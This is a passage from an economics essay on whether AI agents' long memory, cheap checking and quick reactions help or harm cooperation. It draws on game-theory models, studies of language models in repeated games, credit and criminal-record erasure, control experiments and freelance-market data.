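The researchers then put these forgetting rates into a simulation in which nine strategies competed over many generations. Cooperation fell to 6%, and players who always defected took over in 83% of the runs. Even with the lower error rates from the five-partner groups, cooperation reached only 13%. In the follow-up experiment, *Is Cooperative Memory Special?*, a heavier penalty for forgetting a defection did not improve recall.

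People do cooperate outside the laboratory, so they probably don't use tit-for-tat from memory. Stevens, Volstorf and colleagues suggest that people sort their partners into types or form a general impression over many meetings. That would also explain how someone can forget nearly every favour from a friend and still know the friend is reliable.

Later simulations by Stevens, Woike and colleagues, in *Social contact patterns can buffer costs of forgetting*, compared players who guess a forgotten move with players who fall back on the last meeting they remember. Cooperation averaged 17% among those who guessed and 62% among those who used an older memory. It reached 98% with no forgetting. Forgetting reduced cooperation less when players met a few partners often and the rest rarely, as people do, because they had less time to forget their frequent partners.

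The two sets of results are compatible because they concern different kinds of forgetting. Ma and colleagues removed only old information, which helped slightly. The forgetting that Stevens and colleagues studied corrupts the recent record, so how a partner is treated no longer depends on what the partner does. Cooperation could therefore easily improve if an AI agent replaces a person with a poor memory. The worry about perfect recall applies mainly to relationships in which people remember recent events and have forgotten older ones.

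### Language models with longer records

With AI agents, researchers can change the length of a record and nothing else. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Memory Curse*, using seven language models and four games. One game was the prisoner's dilemma. In the second, a public goods game, players decide whether to pay into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally. In the third, a trust game, one player invests with another, who can return part of the gain or keep it. In the fourth, the traveler's dilemma, each player claims a sum of money, and whoever claims less gets a bonus at the other's expense.

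Two or three copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds. In the prompt, the researchers told the agents that there was a 99% chance of another round after each one, and that they should maximise their long-term reward. The agents had to write out their reasoning before each choice. Between runs, the researchers changed how many past rounds the agents could see, from none to 80.

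With no history, cooperation was close to zero for most models in the public goods and trust games. Showing the models a couple of past rounds usually raised it sharply. Beyond that, longer histories reduced cooperation in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game, though the size of the drop varied greatly.

| Model and game | 2 rounds visible | 10 rounds visible | 80 rounds visible |
|---|---|---|---|
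| GPT-OSS-120B, trust game | 92.7% | 57.6% | 7.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, traveler's dilemma | 88.9% | 34.7% | 8.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, prisoner's dilemma | 92.1% | 23.4% | 20.6% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, public goods game | 82.6% | 63.1% | 45.8% |
| Mistral-7B, trust game | 37.8% | 39.3% | 34.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, public goods game | 99.8% | 100% | 100% |

The count of 18 includes falls as small as Mistral-7B's three points in the trust game. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated almost perfectly at every record length of one round or more. So the effect is common, but whether it appears depends heavily on the game.

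To rule out the possibility that long prompts simply confuse the models, Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds visible in the trust game but replaced the oldest 78 with invented rounds in which everyone had cooperated. Cooperation recovered substantially in all five models they tested this way, and it recovered less when they kept more of the real rounds. The record's contents therefore mattered more than its length. A business could hardly use this fix, however, because it requires lying to the agent about its partner.

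In the agents' written reasoning, words about trust and continued cooperation became rarer as the record grew, while words about risk and betrayal stayed about as frequent. In GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning, cooperative language fell by 57%. Cooperation seems to have suffered more because the agents stopped planning for a shared future than because they became suspicious.

Longer records usually did less harm when the researchers told the models to choose without writing any reasoning. In the trust game with 80 rounds visible, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time without reasoning and 6.9% with it. This fits other findings that reasoning models sometimes cooperate less. Among the exceptions was Gemma-3-12B, which earned more in the trust game when it reasoned, with either two or 80 rounds visible.

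Liu and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning from the public goods game. They selected examples with reasoning about long-term consequences, regardless of the choice it led to. With 80 rounds visible, cooperation in the public goods game rose from 50% to almost 100% after retraining. It also rose in the three games not covered by the training examples, from 85% to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma, from 35% to 100% in the trust game, and from 17% to 96% in the traveler's dilemma.

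This is good evidence that a model can keep a long record and still cooperate. It is weaker evidence that looking ahead is the reason, because 98% of the selected examples happened to end in cooperation, so the model may partly have learned to cooperate regardless. A model that always cooperates does well against copies of itself, but a supplier would soon learn that it could cheat the model every month.

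All seven models had open weights, so anyone can download and run them, and none was among the strongest of 2026. GPT-OSS-120B, the largest judging by the models' names, had the biggest fall in cooperation, so size alone did not prevent the effect. In *Coopshift*, an overlapping team (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 small open-weight models at different stages of training. Increasing the visible record from two rounds to forty cut cooperation by about 1 percentage point in models that had only learned to predict text, by 8 points in models that had then learned from demonstrations of good answers, and by 11 points after further training on preferences or rewards. If this holds for larger models, the sensitivity to long records comes mostly from the training that turns a model into an assistant, and developers could presumably change it.

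Tests on commercial models are fewer and harder to compare. In *How memory can affect collective and cooperative behaviors* (Hishiki, Arita and Suzuki, 2026), 100 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older Google model, moved around a two-dimensional space and played the prisoner's dilemma with whoever was nearby. Among agents with assigned personalities, some of them anxious or disagreeable, cooperation fell from 90% to 8% when they could see their last three meetings with each neighbour instead of none. Without personalities, it fell only from 96% to 51%.

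The Gemini agents did best with no history, unlike the students and most of the models in *The Memory Curse*. One likely reason is that the Gemini agents could always see whether their neighbours were currently cooperating, so even those without a history knew something about their partners.

*CoopEval* (2026) tested models including versions of Gemini and Claude in reputation systems, where agents see how a new partner has treated others. Shorter records worked better there too, and adding information about the partner's own past partners did slightly more harm than good. Oddly, the agents cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the last round than with one who had no history.

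Small changes in wording can outweigh effects like these. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), pairs of agents played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Describing the same personality in a different format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points, while presenting the game's history in a different format changed it by 6. The study did not vary how much history the agents saw in this game, but an effect of 8 or 11 points in one set-up could easily disappear in another. None of these tests varied the length of the record for the leading models of late 2026, so it is unknown whether those models have the same weakness.

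### Institutions that forget on purpose

Legislators sometimes decide that a true and useful record should disappear. US law requires credit bureaus to remove a personal bankruptcy from credit reports after ten years. Lenders would like to keep the information, but the law removes it because former bankrupts need credit too.

To see who gains and who loses when lenders can't see old bankruptcies, suppose 100 people each want to borrow $1,000 for a year. Ten of them went bankrupt long ago and have a 20% chance of defaulting, while the other ninety have a 4% chance. A defaulter repays nothing, and lenders compete until they only break even. If lenders can see the old bankruptcies, they must charge those ten people 25% interest and everyone else about 4.2%. If they can't, the average chance of default is 5.6% and everyone pays about 5.9%. The ten save a lot of money, which the ninety cover by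 paying slightly more for their loans. Lenders lose little once they have adjusted their rates.

Musto (2004), in *What Happens When Information Leaves a Market?*, found that borrowers' credit scores jumped when their bankruptcies were removed from their credit reports after ten years. Banks then gave them more credit cards with higher total limits. Later, their scores fell and they missed more payments than their full history would have predicted. So the old bankruptcies were still useful information for lenders, and some of the new credit went to people who could not manage it.

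*Bankruptcy: Is It Enough to Forgive or Must We Also Forget?* (Elul and Gottardi, 2015) shows how erasure might nevertheless improve borrowers' behaviour. A business owner who pays 25% interest keeps little of any profit and so has little reason to work hard. If erasure lowers the rate to 5.9%, the owner has more reason to work hard and a good credit record to protect again. But people who know that the record will be erased have less to fear from a first default.

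In the example, suppose that cheaper credit cuts the ten former bankrupts' chance of default from 20% to 8%. Total defaults then fall unless the weaker deterrent raises the other ninety's chance of default from 4% to more than about 5.3%. Whether erasure is worthwhile therefore depends on how strongly each group responds. Musto's borrowers did worse, on average, than their improved scores implied, but we can't tell from his data how many other people became more careless because they expected a fresh start.

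Elul and Gottardi also argue that the government has to impose this kind of forgetting. Even if all lenders would do better in a market where nobody saw old defaults, any one of them could profit by looking at them.

Employers face the same issue with criminal records. In England and Wales, many convictions become "spent" after a period that depends on the sentence, and applicants then don't have to mention them for most jobs, though work with children is among the exceptions. The rule gives people with a conviction a reason not to reoffend, because it helps them get jobs that they could lose if they did.

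In *Expungement of Criminal Convictions*, Prescott and Starr (2020) followed people in Michigan whose convictions had been removed from public view. Within a year, their wages were about 22% higher than their earlier trend predicted, mostly because people with little or no work found better jobs. Few people in the study offended again. But only people who had stayed out of trouble for years could apply, and judges chose among them, so the results might be worse if the state cleared everyone's record automatically.

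When employers can't see criminal records, they lose information that might have prevented a bad hire, and they may rely on cruder signals such as race instead. For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination*, Agan and Starr (2018) sent out fictitious applications before and after New Jersey and New York City barred employers from asking about convictions on application forms. Among employers that had to drop the question, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar black applicants before the ban and 43% more after it. Employers who could no longer see who had a record apparently guessed from race, which hurt black applicants without one.

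AI agents may make these laws less effective. After a credit bureau deletes an entry, an agent could reconstruct it from any surviving news stories and court notices, which were once hard to search. When an employer can't see criminal records, its agent could also infer convictions from better evidence than race or address. This might reduce the unfairness to people without convictions, but it might also defeat the law's purpose for people who have them.

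### Forgiving without forgetting

People who doubt that forgetting is necessary point out that a player can remember a defection and still forgive it. A player using generous tit-for-tat, for example, knows what the partner did and still cooperates after some defections. An agent could even count each partner's defections and forgive a little less after each one.

*Conditional cooperation with longer memory* (Glynatsi, Akin and colleagues, 2024) characterises two-player strategies that react only to the opponent's last few moves. Some of these strategies can sustain full cooperation in equilibrium even if the opponent remembers far more. So with the right rule, a firm can base its decisions on a supplier's last three deliveries without inviting exploitation, even if the supplier keeps longer records.

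AI agents make mistakes often enough to need such a rule. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) compares the play of five recent models with a set of simple strategies. The models' moves differed from those of the closest strategy in 7% to 21% of rounds. It is doubtful that all of these differences were mistakes, but if they were, two generous players would still cooperate in 84% of rounds at the lowest error rate and 66% at the highest, while two strict tit-for-tat players would cooperate in only half.

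Agents can also explain themselves. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games* (2026), agents without a particular personality returned to cooperation after mutual defection 9% of the time when they couldn't exchange messages and 22% when they could. Messages about what an agent planned to do next helped its partner recognise a defection as an accident. If the supplier with the broken van can explain the late delivery and be believed, the manufacturer doesn't need to forget it.

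Among strangers, cooperation may depend on long records. *Indirect Reciprocity with Simple Records* (Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky, 2020) models a large population whose members meet at random and see only a permanent count of the other person's defections. Two people cooperate if both their counts are below some threshold, and otherwise they defect. With a threshold of five, for example, people can defect by accident a few times and still find willing partners, while someone who cheats regularly soon runs out of them.

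The arrangement has a weakness, because the count treats punishment and cheating alike, so someone who defects against a known cheat also gets a mark. The loss of cooperation from a mark must be large enough to stop people from cheating a cooperator, but small enough that they will still defect against a cheat. In the earlier payoff table, cheating a cooperator gains 2 and defecting against a defector gains 1, so the loss would have to be more than 2 and less than 1, which is impossible. If cheating a cooperator gained only 0.5, and cooperating with a cheat meant losing 3, a loss between 0.5 and 3 could meet both conditions.

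A fuller record would remove the problem by showing whom each person had defected against. In a later paper, *Record-Keeping and Cooperation in Large Societies* (2021), Clark, Fudenberg and Wolitzky prove that records that reflect both players' actions can support much more cooperation. But the agents in *CoopEval* did slightly worse with richer records. The theory assumes that players know how to use the extra information, and current language models may not.

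An agent that remembers everything can promise to ignore some of it, but the promise is not always credible. Two firms that trade every month can easily believe such a promise from each other, because each forgives for the sake of future business. A lender that deals with a borrower only once has no such reason to forgive. It wants to know about an old bankruptcy, and it loses money each time it keeps a promise not to look.

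Telling a language model to disregard something may not work, even when its owner is sincere. In one test in *Coopshift*, models chose whether to contribute in what they were told was the last round of a public goods game. Keeping the money always paid more in that round, so past behaviour had no bearing on what they could earn. Yet showing them the record lowered contributions by 12 to 16 points on average, though models differed widely. Keeping the old entries out of the agent's context window would be safer, and an operator can easily do that while storing the full log elsewhere.

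The partner then has to trust the operator not to consult the log. ARIA hopes to make it possible to prove that a log has been deleted, which would remove the need for that trust. But deletion would also destroy evidence for any later dispute and help anyone who had done something seriously wrong. The operator could instead leave the log with a third party that opens it only for certain purposes, much as an old conviction stays hidden from a shop hiring staff but not from a nursery.

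An agent can also do worse if it forgets and its partner doesn't. When Liu and colleagues paired an agent that saw two past rounds with one that saw 80, the agent with the short record kept trying to cooperate and the other often didn't. For Llama-4-Scout-17B in the trust game, their cooperation rates differed by 28 points. A firm that shortens its own agent's record therefore wants its partner to do the same, but each has some reason to keep a copy of the longer record.

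## Costly verification: does cheap checking strengthen or weaken trust?

In the simplest model, cheaper checking helps cooperation, because a firm can punish only the betrayals it finds out about. Suppose the manufacturer cooperates until a check exposes the supplier, and then defects forever. Each round's check catches cheating with probability m. A supplier that keeps cheating earns 5 a round until a check exposes it and 1 a round after that, while an honest one earns 3. Honesty is the better choice when

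δ ≥ 1/(1 + m).

If the check catches every cheat, the supplier needs a discount factor of 1/2, as before. If it catches one cheat in ten, the supplier needs a discount factor of 0.91.

But checking also changes what the two sides know about each other and how well each would manage alone. Economists have found several ways the harm from these changes can outweigh the benefit of extra detection.

### Threats that a well-informed buyer won't carry out

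Crémer (1995) showed in *Arm's Length Relationships* that making information about someone's performance easier to get can weaken their incentive to work. When the information explains a failure, it can make a threat against them harder to commit to.

Suppose a buyer hires a contractor for one job and may hire the same contractor for a second. Half of all contractors are able. An able contractor succeeds 90% of the time by working hard and 50% of the time by coasting. The others succeed 20% of the time whatever they do. Working hard costs an able contractor $3,000 worth of effort, and the second job is worth $10,000 to them.

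If the buyer sees only whether the job succeeded, they should replace a contractor who fails, because only about 11% of contractors who fail are able, compared with half of new ones. The threat to drop a contractor who fails is therefore credible. Hard work cuts an able contractor's risk of losing the second job from 50% to 10%. That reduction is worth $4,000 to them, so they work hard.

Suppose an AI agent can read the project files and easily tell the buyer how able the contractor is. The buyer will keep an able contractor who has failed, even if the files show that they coasted, because they are still a better prospect than a stranger. Able contractors can foresee this, so they coast, and the success rate on the first job falls from 55% to 35%. The buyer chooses better for the second job, but that job is the last, so nobody has a reason to work hard on it, and its success rate rises only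 from about 40% to 42.5%.

So a buyer's threat to drop a contractor over a bad result is more effective when the buyer checks results, but it can become empty if the buyer also checks the reasons for them. A buyer who hires many contractors has some protection against this, because keeping one who coasted would show the others that they can coast too. A buyer could also let the agent see the finished work but not the files, but would then drop some able people who worked hard and had bad luck.

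### When the alternative to trust improves

Informal promises hold only if losing the relationship would hurt. Suppose a relationship is worth 10 a round to a firm, and breaking a promise would bring it a one-off gain of 12. Afterwards its partner would deal with it only under a formal contract, which is worth 4 a round. By breaking the promise the firm would lose 6 in every later round, so it keeps its word if

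6δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 12, or δ ≥ 2/3.

If better measurement makes the formal contract worth 8 a round, a firm that breaks its promise would lose only 2 in each later round, and the condition becomes δ ≥ 6/7. A firm with a discount factor of 0.8 could make a believable promise before, but now it can't. Its partner will insist on the formal contract from the start, so the firm earns 8 a round instead of 10.

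*Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1993) makes this argument about employers and workers. A worker's real contribution is often too subtle to prove in court, so a formal contract has to reward something countable. The US retailer Sears paid its repair-shop mechanics according to the profit on repairs that customers authorised, and the mechanics misled customers into authorising unnecessary repairs. A supervisor can often see the real contribution and reward it with a bonus, but the worker has to trust the firm to pay it.

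In the model, a measure is distorted if effort affects it a lot on some days and very little on others. Baker and colleagues illustrate their results with a discount rate of 8% and a particular cost of effort. With those values, if effort counts fourfold in the measure one day in four and hardly at all on the other days, the formal contract is so poor that the firm can credibly promise a large informal bonus. By their formulas, the worker's output, net of the cost of effort, then reaches 94% of the ideal. If the measure improves so that effort counts double on half the days, the firm can credibly promise only a small bonus, and the figure falls to 58%. With a slightly better measure, the firm can't credibly promise any informal bonus, and the figure falls to 52%. Further improvements raise the figure, but it returns to 94% only when the measure is nearly perfect.

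With these numbers, moderately good measures are the dangerous ones. An AI agent's measure of a supplier might well fall in that range if the agent counts late deliveries perfectly but can't judge whether the supplier makes an effort in an emergency.

The result reverses when the formal contract is too poor for anyone to use alone. A breach then ends the relationship, and slightly better measures make continuing it more valuable without improving what the parties get after a breach. In the example, cooperation with a fallback of zero requires a discount factor of at least 12/22, or about 0.55. If better measures raise the value of the relationship from 10 to 13 a round, the required discount factor falls to 12/25, or 0.48.

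Baker and colleagues think this explains Lincoln Electric, a maker of welding equipment whose workers earned about half their pay by the item. The other half was a year-end bonus based on a supervisor's opinion of such things as their dependability and ideas. The bonuses came to about twice the company's net income, so the company had a strong temptation not to pay them. But productivity was more than twice the industry average, partly because of the pay per item, and cheating the workers would have put that at risk. This reading of one well-known company is plausible, but it doesn't test the theory.

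AI agents will probably improve the fallback, since they can also draft the formal contract and find a replacement partner. They may prefer formal contracts as well. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Kirshner and colleagues in which language models acting as employers favoured enforceable incentives over arrangements that relied on trust.

Firms can also use ownership to sustain an informal deal. In *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 2001), whether a buyer owns its supplier affects how strongly each side is tempted to break a promise, so a firm can choose the form of ownership that makes its promises easiest to keep.

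### Checking as a sign of distrust

People may also work less hard because they resent the check. In the experiment in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (Falk and Kosfeld, 2006), a worker started with 120 points and an employer with none. The employer could first set a minimum for the worker to give. The worker then decided how many points to give up, and the employer received two for each one. Workers stated what they would give with and without the minimum.

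A selfish worker gives nothing unless forced, so a minimum should only help the employer. It lowered the average instead.

| Minimum available to the employer | Average given without the minimum | Average given with it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25.1 | 12.2 |
| 10 | 23.0 | 17.5 |
| 20 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

The lowest minimum, 5, did the most damage because it offended workers who would have given far more and brought in little from those who would have given nothing. Most of the workers who reacted badly told Falk and Kosfeld they saw the minimum as a sign of distrust.

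Later experiments found the same reaction but a weaker effect. Ziegelmeyer, Schmelz and Ploner (2012), in *Hidden costs of control*, repeated the experiment four times with the two lower minimums and largely confirmed that control has hidden costs, but the costs were usually too small to make control clearly backfire. Schmelz and Ziegelmeyer (2020) found that control worked significantly better over the internet than in the laboratory, and that employers earned most with the highest level of control.

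In a field experiment with people doing short paid tasks online, Herz and Zihlmann (2024) introduced a control into an existing working relationship. Performance stayed the same on simple tasks but fell on difficult ones, mainly among people who had worked harder than their pay alone would explain. Employers who give difficult work to such people therefore risk the most by checking it. Automatic checks are also least likely to measure what matters when the work is difficult.

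When checking takes a lot of effort, a manager has to single someone out for it, and that person can reasonably wonder why. An AI agent could reduce this problem by checking everyone's work by default, which puts no one in particular under suspicion. The checks could still feel like a loss of freedom, and an existing team will notice that their employer chose to introduce them.

### Debt that nobody investigates

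Some financial markets depend on neither side checking what it is trading. Companies and banks with spare cash lend it overnight against bonds, and these deals go through in minutes because nobody studies the bonds first. In *Ignorance, Debt and Financial Crises*, the economists Tri Vi Dang, Gary Gorton and Bengt Holmström argue that debt suits such markets because it pays a fixed sum unless the borrower does very badly, so information about the borrower seldom affects what the debt is worth.

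Suppose a bond will pay $100 with a probability of 99% and $60 otherwise. Its fair price is $99.60. A buyer who knew the payout in advance would avoid a loss of $39.60 one time in a hundred, so the information is worth about 40 cents. If the research costs $2, nobody does it. The buyer and the seller then know equally little, so neither has to fear that the other is taking advantage, and a company that needs cash today can sell the bond at once.

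If AI agents cut the cost of the research to 10 cents, it becomes worth doing. Buyers who look will refuse the bad bonds, and the rest have to worry that the seller has looked and is getting rid of one. The seller could try to make research pointless by lowering the price, but it would have to fall to $70 before a buyer gained less than 10 cents by looking. More likely, buyers will look, and a company with a bad bond will find no one to take it at the usual price on the day it needs the money.

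Dang, Gorton and Holmström argue that a financial crisis starts when bad news makes default more likely, people who never studied the bonds begin to study them, and the trade that relied on their ignorance stops. In the example, this happens when the chance of default passes about 5.3% if research costs $2. If research costs 10 cents, it happens at about 0.25%, so a much smaller shock would be enough.

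The danger is greatest when only some traders have the information. If a free and reliable analysis of every bond were public, sound bonds would trade at $100 and bad ones at $60, and nobody would need to fear trading with someone better informed. But anyone holding a bad bond would then get only $60 for it, whereas every holder could count on $99.60 when nobody knew which bonds were bad. Prediction can undermine insurance in the same way.

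Ignorance also harms people. If nobody studies the loans behind a bond, lenders have less reason to turn away borrowers who can't repay. Before the 2008 crisis, many investors relied on ratings when they bought bonds backed by US mortgages, and the losses spread far beyond the people who had traded them. If those loans had been easy to analyze, the bonds would have been harder to trade, and many people would have been better off.

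### Effort in place of facts

When a fact is too hard to check, institutions often ask people to show effort instead. AI agents may make the fact easier to check, but they also make the effort easier to fake, and these changes may happen at different times.

Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued for such effort in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982). They considered ordeals, which are burdens that do no good in themselves but deter people who don't need the help. Suppose an office has $10,000 for 100 poor people but can't tell them from 300 better-off people who also want it. If everyone claims, each gets $25. The office then adds a form that takes a morning to fill in. A morning is worth $20 to a poor applicant and $120 to a better-off one, so only the poor apply. Each gets $100, or $80 after subtracting the value of the morning. The form wastes $2,000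 worth of poor people's time, but they still gain more than three times as much as they would without it.

If an AI agent can fill in the form for $1, all 400 people apply again and each is left with $24. *Artificial Effort* (2026) suggests this could easily happen. It tested language models on the standard tasks economists use to measure people's effort. Accuracy varied a lot between models, but at the usual pay for online experiments, every model cost only a small fraction of what a person would earn for the same work. An ordeal that requires someone to turn up in person would still work.

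But the office could also use AI to check applicants' income records. If each check costs $1, the office can check all 400 people and pay each poor applicant $96. That is better than the ordeal ever was, and it includes poor people who couldn't spare a morning because they were ill or caring for someone. But it misses people whose need doesn't appear in any record, such as someone who just lost a job that paid cash.

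Job applications show what happens when the effort needed falls first. The earlier example of the hundred applicants used invented figures, but *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) uses real data from about 61,000 coding jobs advertised on Freelancer.com between January 2021 and July 2024. About 212,000 freelancers sent 2.7 million applications, each with a price and a short written proposal.

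Galdin and Silbert had a language model score the proposals from 0 to 18, mainly on whether they dealt with the details of the particular job. A proposal that was nearly a copy of another by the same freelancer got no credit for tailoring. They also used click records to measure how long each person spent on an application. Before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the average was about a minute and a half. People who took longer wrote more tailored proposals and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The proposal was useful to employers because it was evidence of effort.

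In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals with one click. Proposals written with it scored 11.9 on average, compared with 5.2 before ChatGPT, and among these, the ones that took longer to write scored lower. Applications per job roughly doubled, from 29 to 63, and a tailored proposal no longer predicted whether the job would go well.

Employers noticed. The table shows how much a freelancer would have to cut their price to raise their chance of getting the job as much as an improvement of one standard deviation (a common measure of how widely values are spread) would. Prices ranged from $30 to $250.

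| Improvement of one standard deviation in | Before ChatGPT | After late March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tailored proposal | $25.67 | $14.85 |
| Reputation on the site | $27.96 | $46.24 |

So employers relied less on proposals and more on track records. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025), which uses data from the same site, also found that employers turned to freelancers' work histories once AI-written letters became common. This helps established freelancers but not talented newcomers, who have no work history to show.

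To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modeled the market as it was before ChatGPT, then removed only the proposals. This is close to the test for dependence on a limit. Without them, the most able fifth of freelancers were hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Wages fell by 5%, partly because employers who can't judge ability choose on price, and more able freelancers in this market tend to have higher costs.

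However, the total gain from trade fell by only 1%, and the freelancers' share of it by 4%. Employers came out slightly ahead because the lower wages more than made up for the weaker work. The simulation also overstates what had happened by 2024, when proposals still carried slightly more than half their old weight. Employers could pay for a better way to judge applicants, but on these estimates they have little financial reason to do so.

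### When cheap checking wins

Replacing the lost signal may be cheap enough to be worthwhile. Galdin and Silbert estimate that employers value a freelancer at the 80th percentile of ability $97 more than one at the 20th. The typical employer in the later period seriously considered about 17 applicants. If an AI agent could set and grade a short piece of trial work for $2 per applicant, testing all of them would cost $34. Applicants might have an AI do the test, but the result would still be informative if they were going to use the same AI on the job. Galdin and Silbert suggest screening that AI can't game, or short trial contracts.

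Such a test would help newcomers most. They have no past dealings to build trust on, which is why a buyer may stay with a mediocre supplier and ignore a better one it doesn't know. Easy verification would let the buyer and the unknown supplier deal at once, and ARIA hopes its tools will do the same for agents that don't trust one another.

For partners who already know each other, the outcome depends on how much checking used to miss. The earlier condition for keeping a promise assumed that the partner always notices a breach. If it notices with probability m, the relationship is worth R a round, the fallback is worth F, and each breach gains g, then the firm keeps its word when

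δ ≥ g/(g + m(R − F)).

Easier checking therefore helps if it raises m(R − F), the chance of getting caught times the loss that follows. Take the relationship worth 10, with a fallback of 4 and a gain of 12 from each breach. If the partner notices only half of all breaches, the firm needs a discount factor of 0.8. If an AI agent catches every breach but also raises the fallback to 6, the firm needs a discount factor of only 0.75, and trust becomes easier. If the agent raises the fallback to 8 instead, the firm needs 0.86, and trust becomes harder.

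So easy checking should do the most good where breaches are easy to hide and partners are hard to replace, as with a specialised supplier whose shortcuts show up only years later. It should do the most harm between partners who already see nearly everything the other does, because it can't improve detection much and mostly makes it easier to leave. The formula applies equally to cartels, whose members want to detect each other's secret discounts.

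All this assumes that the checks are accurate. Suppose a buyer used to open two out of fifty boxes each month, and an AI agent now inspects all fifty but wrongly reports a fault in 1% of the good ones. The buyer could see what was in a box, so false alarms were practically impossible. Now an honest supplier faces at least one in about 39% of months. If the buyer retaliates each time, the supplier looks like a partner who defects by accident far more often than any of the firms in the last section, and even a forgiving buyer would struggle to keep the relationship going.

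A second agent running on the same model would probably repeat many of these errors. A person is a better second inspector, and would have to open only the boxes the agent flagged. If the supplier is honest, that is about one box every two months.

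## Slow communication and inattention: does speed help or harm cooperation?

Quick reactions can help cooperation by limiting the gain from cheating. If a manufacturer discovers that its supplier has been cutting corners but takes six months to respond, the supplier keeps saving money for those six months. The supplier would gain almost nothing if an AI agent responded within a day. Laboratory experiments support this argument, but in some theoretical cases quick reactions make cooperation impossible, and banks have long benefited from customers who react slowly or not at all.

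### Fast reactions when nothing is hidden

In *A Continuous Dilemma*, Friedman and Oprea (2012) had pairs of students play a prisoner's dilemma for 60 seconds at a time. Both students could switch between cooperating and defecting at any time, and each saw the other's switches almost at once. In other sessions, the researchers divided the 60 seconds into eight rounds or allowed only one choice. Mutual cooperation for the whole game earned each student 10 points, and cooperating with a defector earned nothing. The other two payoffs varied.

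| Payoff for defecting against a cooperator | Payoff if both defect | Mutual cooperation, free switching | Mutual cooperation, eight rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 4 | 93.1% | 75.0% |
| 18 | 4 | 89.0% | 50.0% |
| 14 | 8 | 90.5% | 0% |
| 18 | 8 | 81.1% | 0% |

These are medians after the students had played a dozen games. With only one choice, the median was zero for all four sets of payoffs.

The median student took 0.62 seconds to respond to a defection, about 1% of the game. When the payoffs are 18 for defecting against a cooperator and 4 for mutual defection, a defector earns at a rate of 18 instead of the 10 from mutual cooperation until the partner responds. An extra 8 points for 1% of the game comes to 0.08 points, and after that the player risks earning at a rate of 4 instead of 10. In the eight-round game, the partner can't respond until the next round, so the same defection gains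 a full point.

Friedman and Oprea derived a formula for the share of the game that a typical pair spends cooperating, assuming that players don't mind very small losses:

1 − √2 · xτ/(10 − y),

where x is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, y is the payoff if both defect, and τ is the reaction time as a share of the game. With payoffs of 18 and 4, the formula predicts 96% cooperation when τ is 1%, 47% when it is one-eighth, and none when it is a quarter. In further sessions with these payoffs, the researchers varied the number of rounds from two to 60. Cooperation never took hold with two or four rounds, and it came close to the free-switching level with 60.

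Bigoni, Casari and colleagues (2015) reported a similar result in *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time*. Their 240 participants, mostly students in Bologna, could switch choices about six times a second. Experienced players had a median cooperation rate of 91% in games that lasted exactly 60 seconds. When all 23 games are counted, the median was 84% in the 60-second games and 79% in games of exactly 20 seconds.

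But cooperation was only 47% in games that lasted 20 seconds on average and could end at any moment. Bigoni and colleagues attribute this to slow learning. When some games end almost immediately and others run on, players can't easily tell whether they earned more because they cooperated or because the game was long. Most business relationships also end unpredictably, so firms whose agents react instantly may still take a while to learn that they earn more by cooperating.

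An AI agent could react much faster than a student, leaving even less to gain from cheating. Likewise, when sellers keep prices high together, a secret discount earns less the sooner rivals notice it.

### Fast reactions to noisy signals

In both experiments, players knew exactly what their partners had done. Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom (1991) studied what happens when they don't, in *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships*. They compared three changes that all seem to make the future matter more: a lower interest rate, more frequent chances to change behaviour, and quicker reports of what has happened. When partners observe each other perfectly, the three changes have the same effect. When they see only noisy signals, a lower interest rate still helps cooperation, but the other two changes can destroy it.

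To see why, suppose two firms sell a product together and neither can see how carefully the other works. They see only new orders, which arrive at random. On average, three arrive each week if both firms work properly and one if either cuts corners. Each firm earns 3 a week when both work properly and 1 when both cut corners, as in the earlier payoff table. A firm gains 2 by cutting corners for a week, or about 0.29 for a day.

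Suppose the firms look at the orders every day and punish each other after a day without any. The chance of a day without orders is 65% if both firms work properly and 87% if one cuts corners. Cutting corners therefore raises the chance of punishment by 22 percentage points, so the punishment must cost each firm about 1.33 to cancel the gain of 0.29. But firms that work properly also trigger the punishment on 65% of days. This costs each of them 0.86 a day on average, or about 6 a week, which is twice what they earn by cooperating.

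Now suppose the firms see the orders only at the end of each week and punish each other only if there were none at all. The probability of a week without orders is 5.0% if the firms work honestly, and one day of cutting corners raises it to 6.6%. The punishment has to be much harsher, about 17 for each firm, equivalent to roughly 15 weeks of mutual defection. But honest firms trigger it so rarely that it lowers their average payoff by only 0.86 a week. Cooperation is then worth 2.14 a week, more than twice as much as mutual defection.

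Honest firms lose 0.86 per report whether reports are daily or weekly. With weekly reports they lose it once a week instead of seven times, because a single threat deters them from cutting corners on all seven days. For this to work, the firms must not see orders as they come in. A firm that saw an order arrive on Monday would know that the week was safe and could cut corners until Sunday.

A firm whose agent watches a live sales feed might therefore lose cooperation that it had when someone read a weekly report. The partners could restore the delay by having the sales platform hold the figures until the end of the week. They would need the delay less if cheating caused rare events that were strong evidence of it. For instance, if cutting corners made safety complaints ten times as likely, a complaint would be equally strong evidence whether the firms checked every day or every week.

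### Why banks need some depositors to stay put

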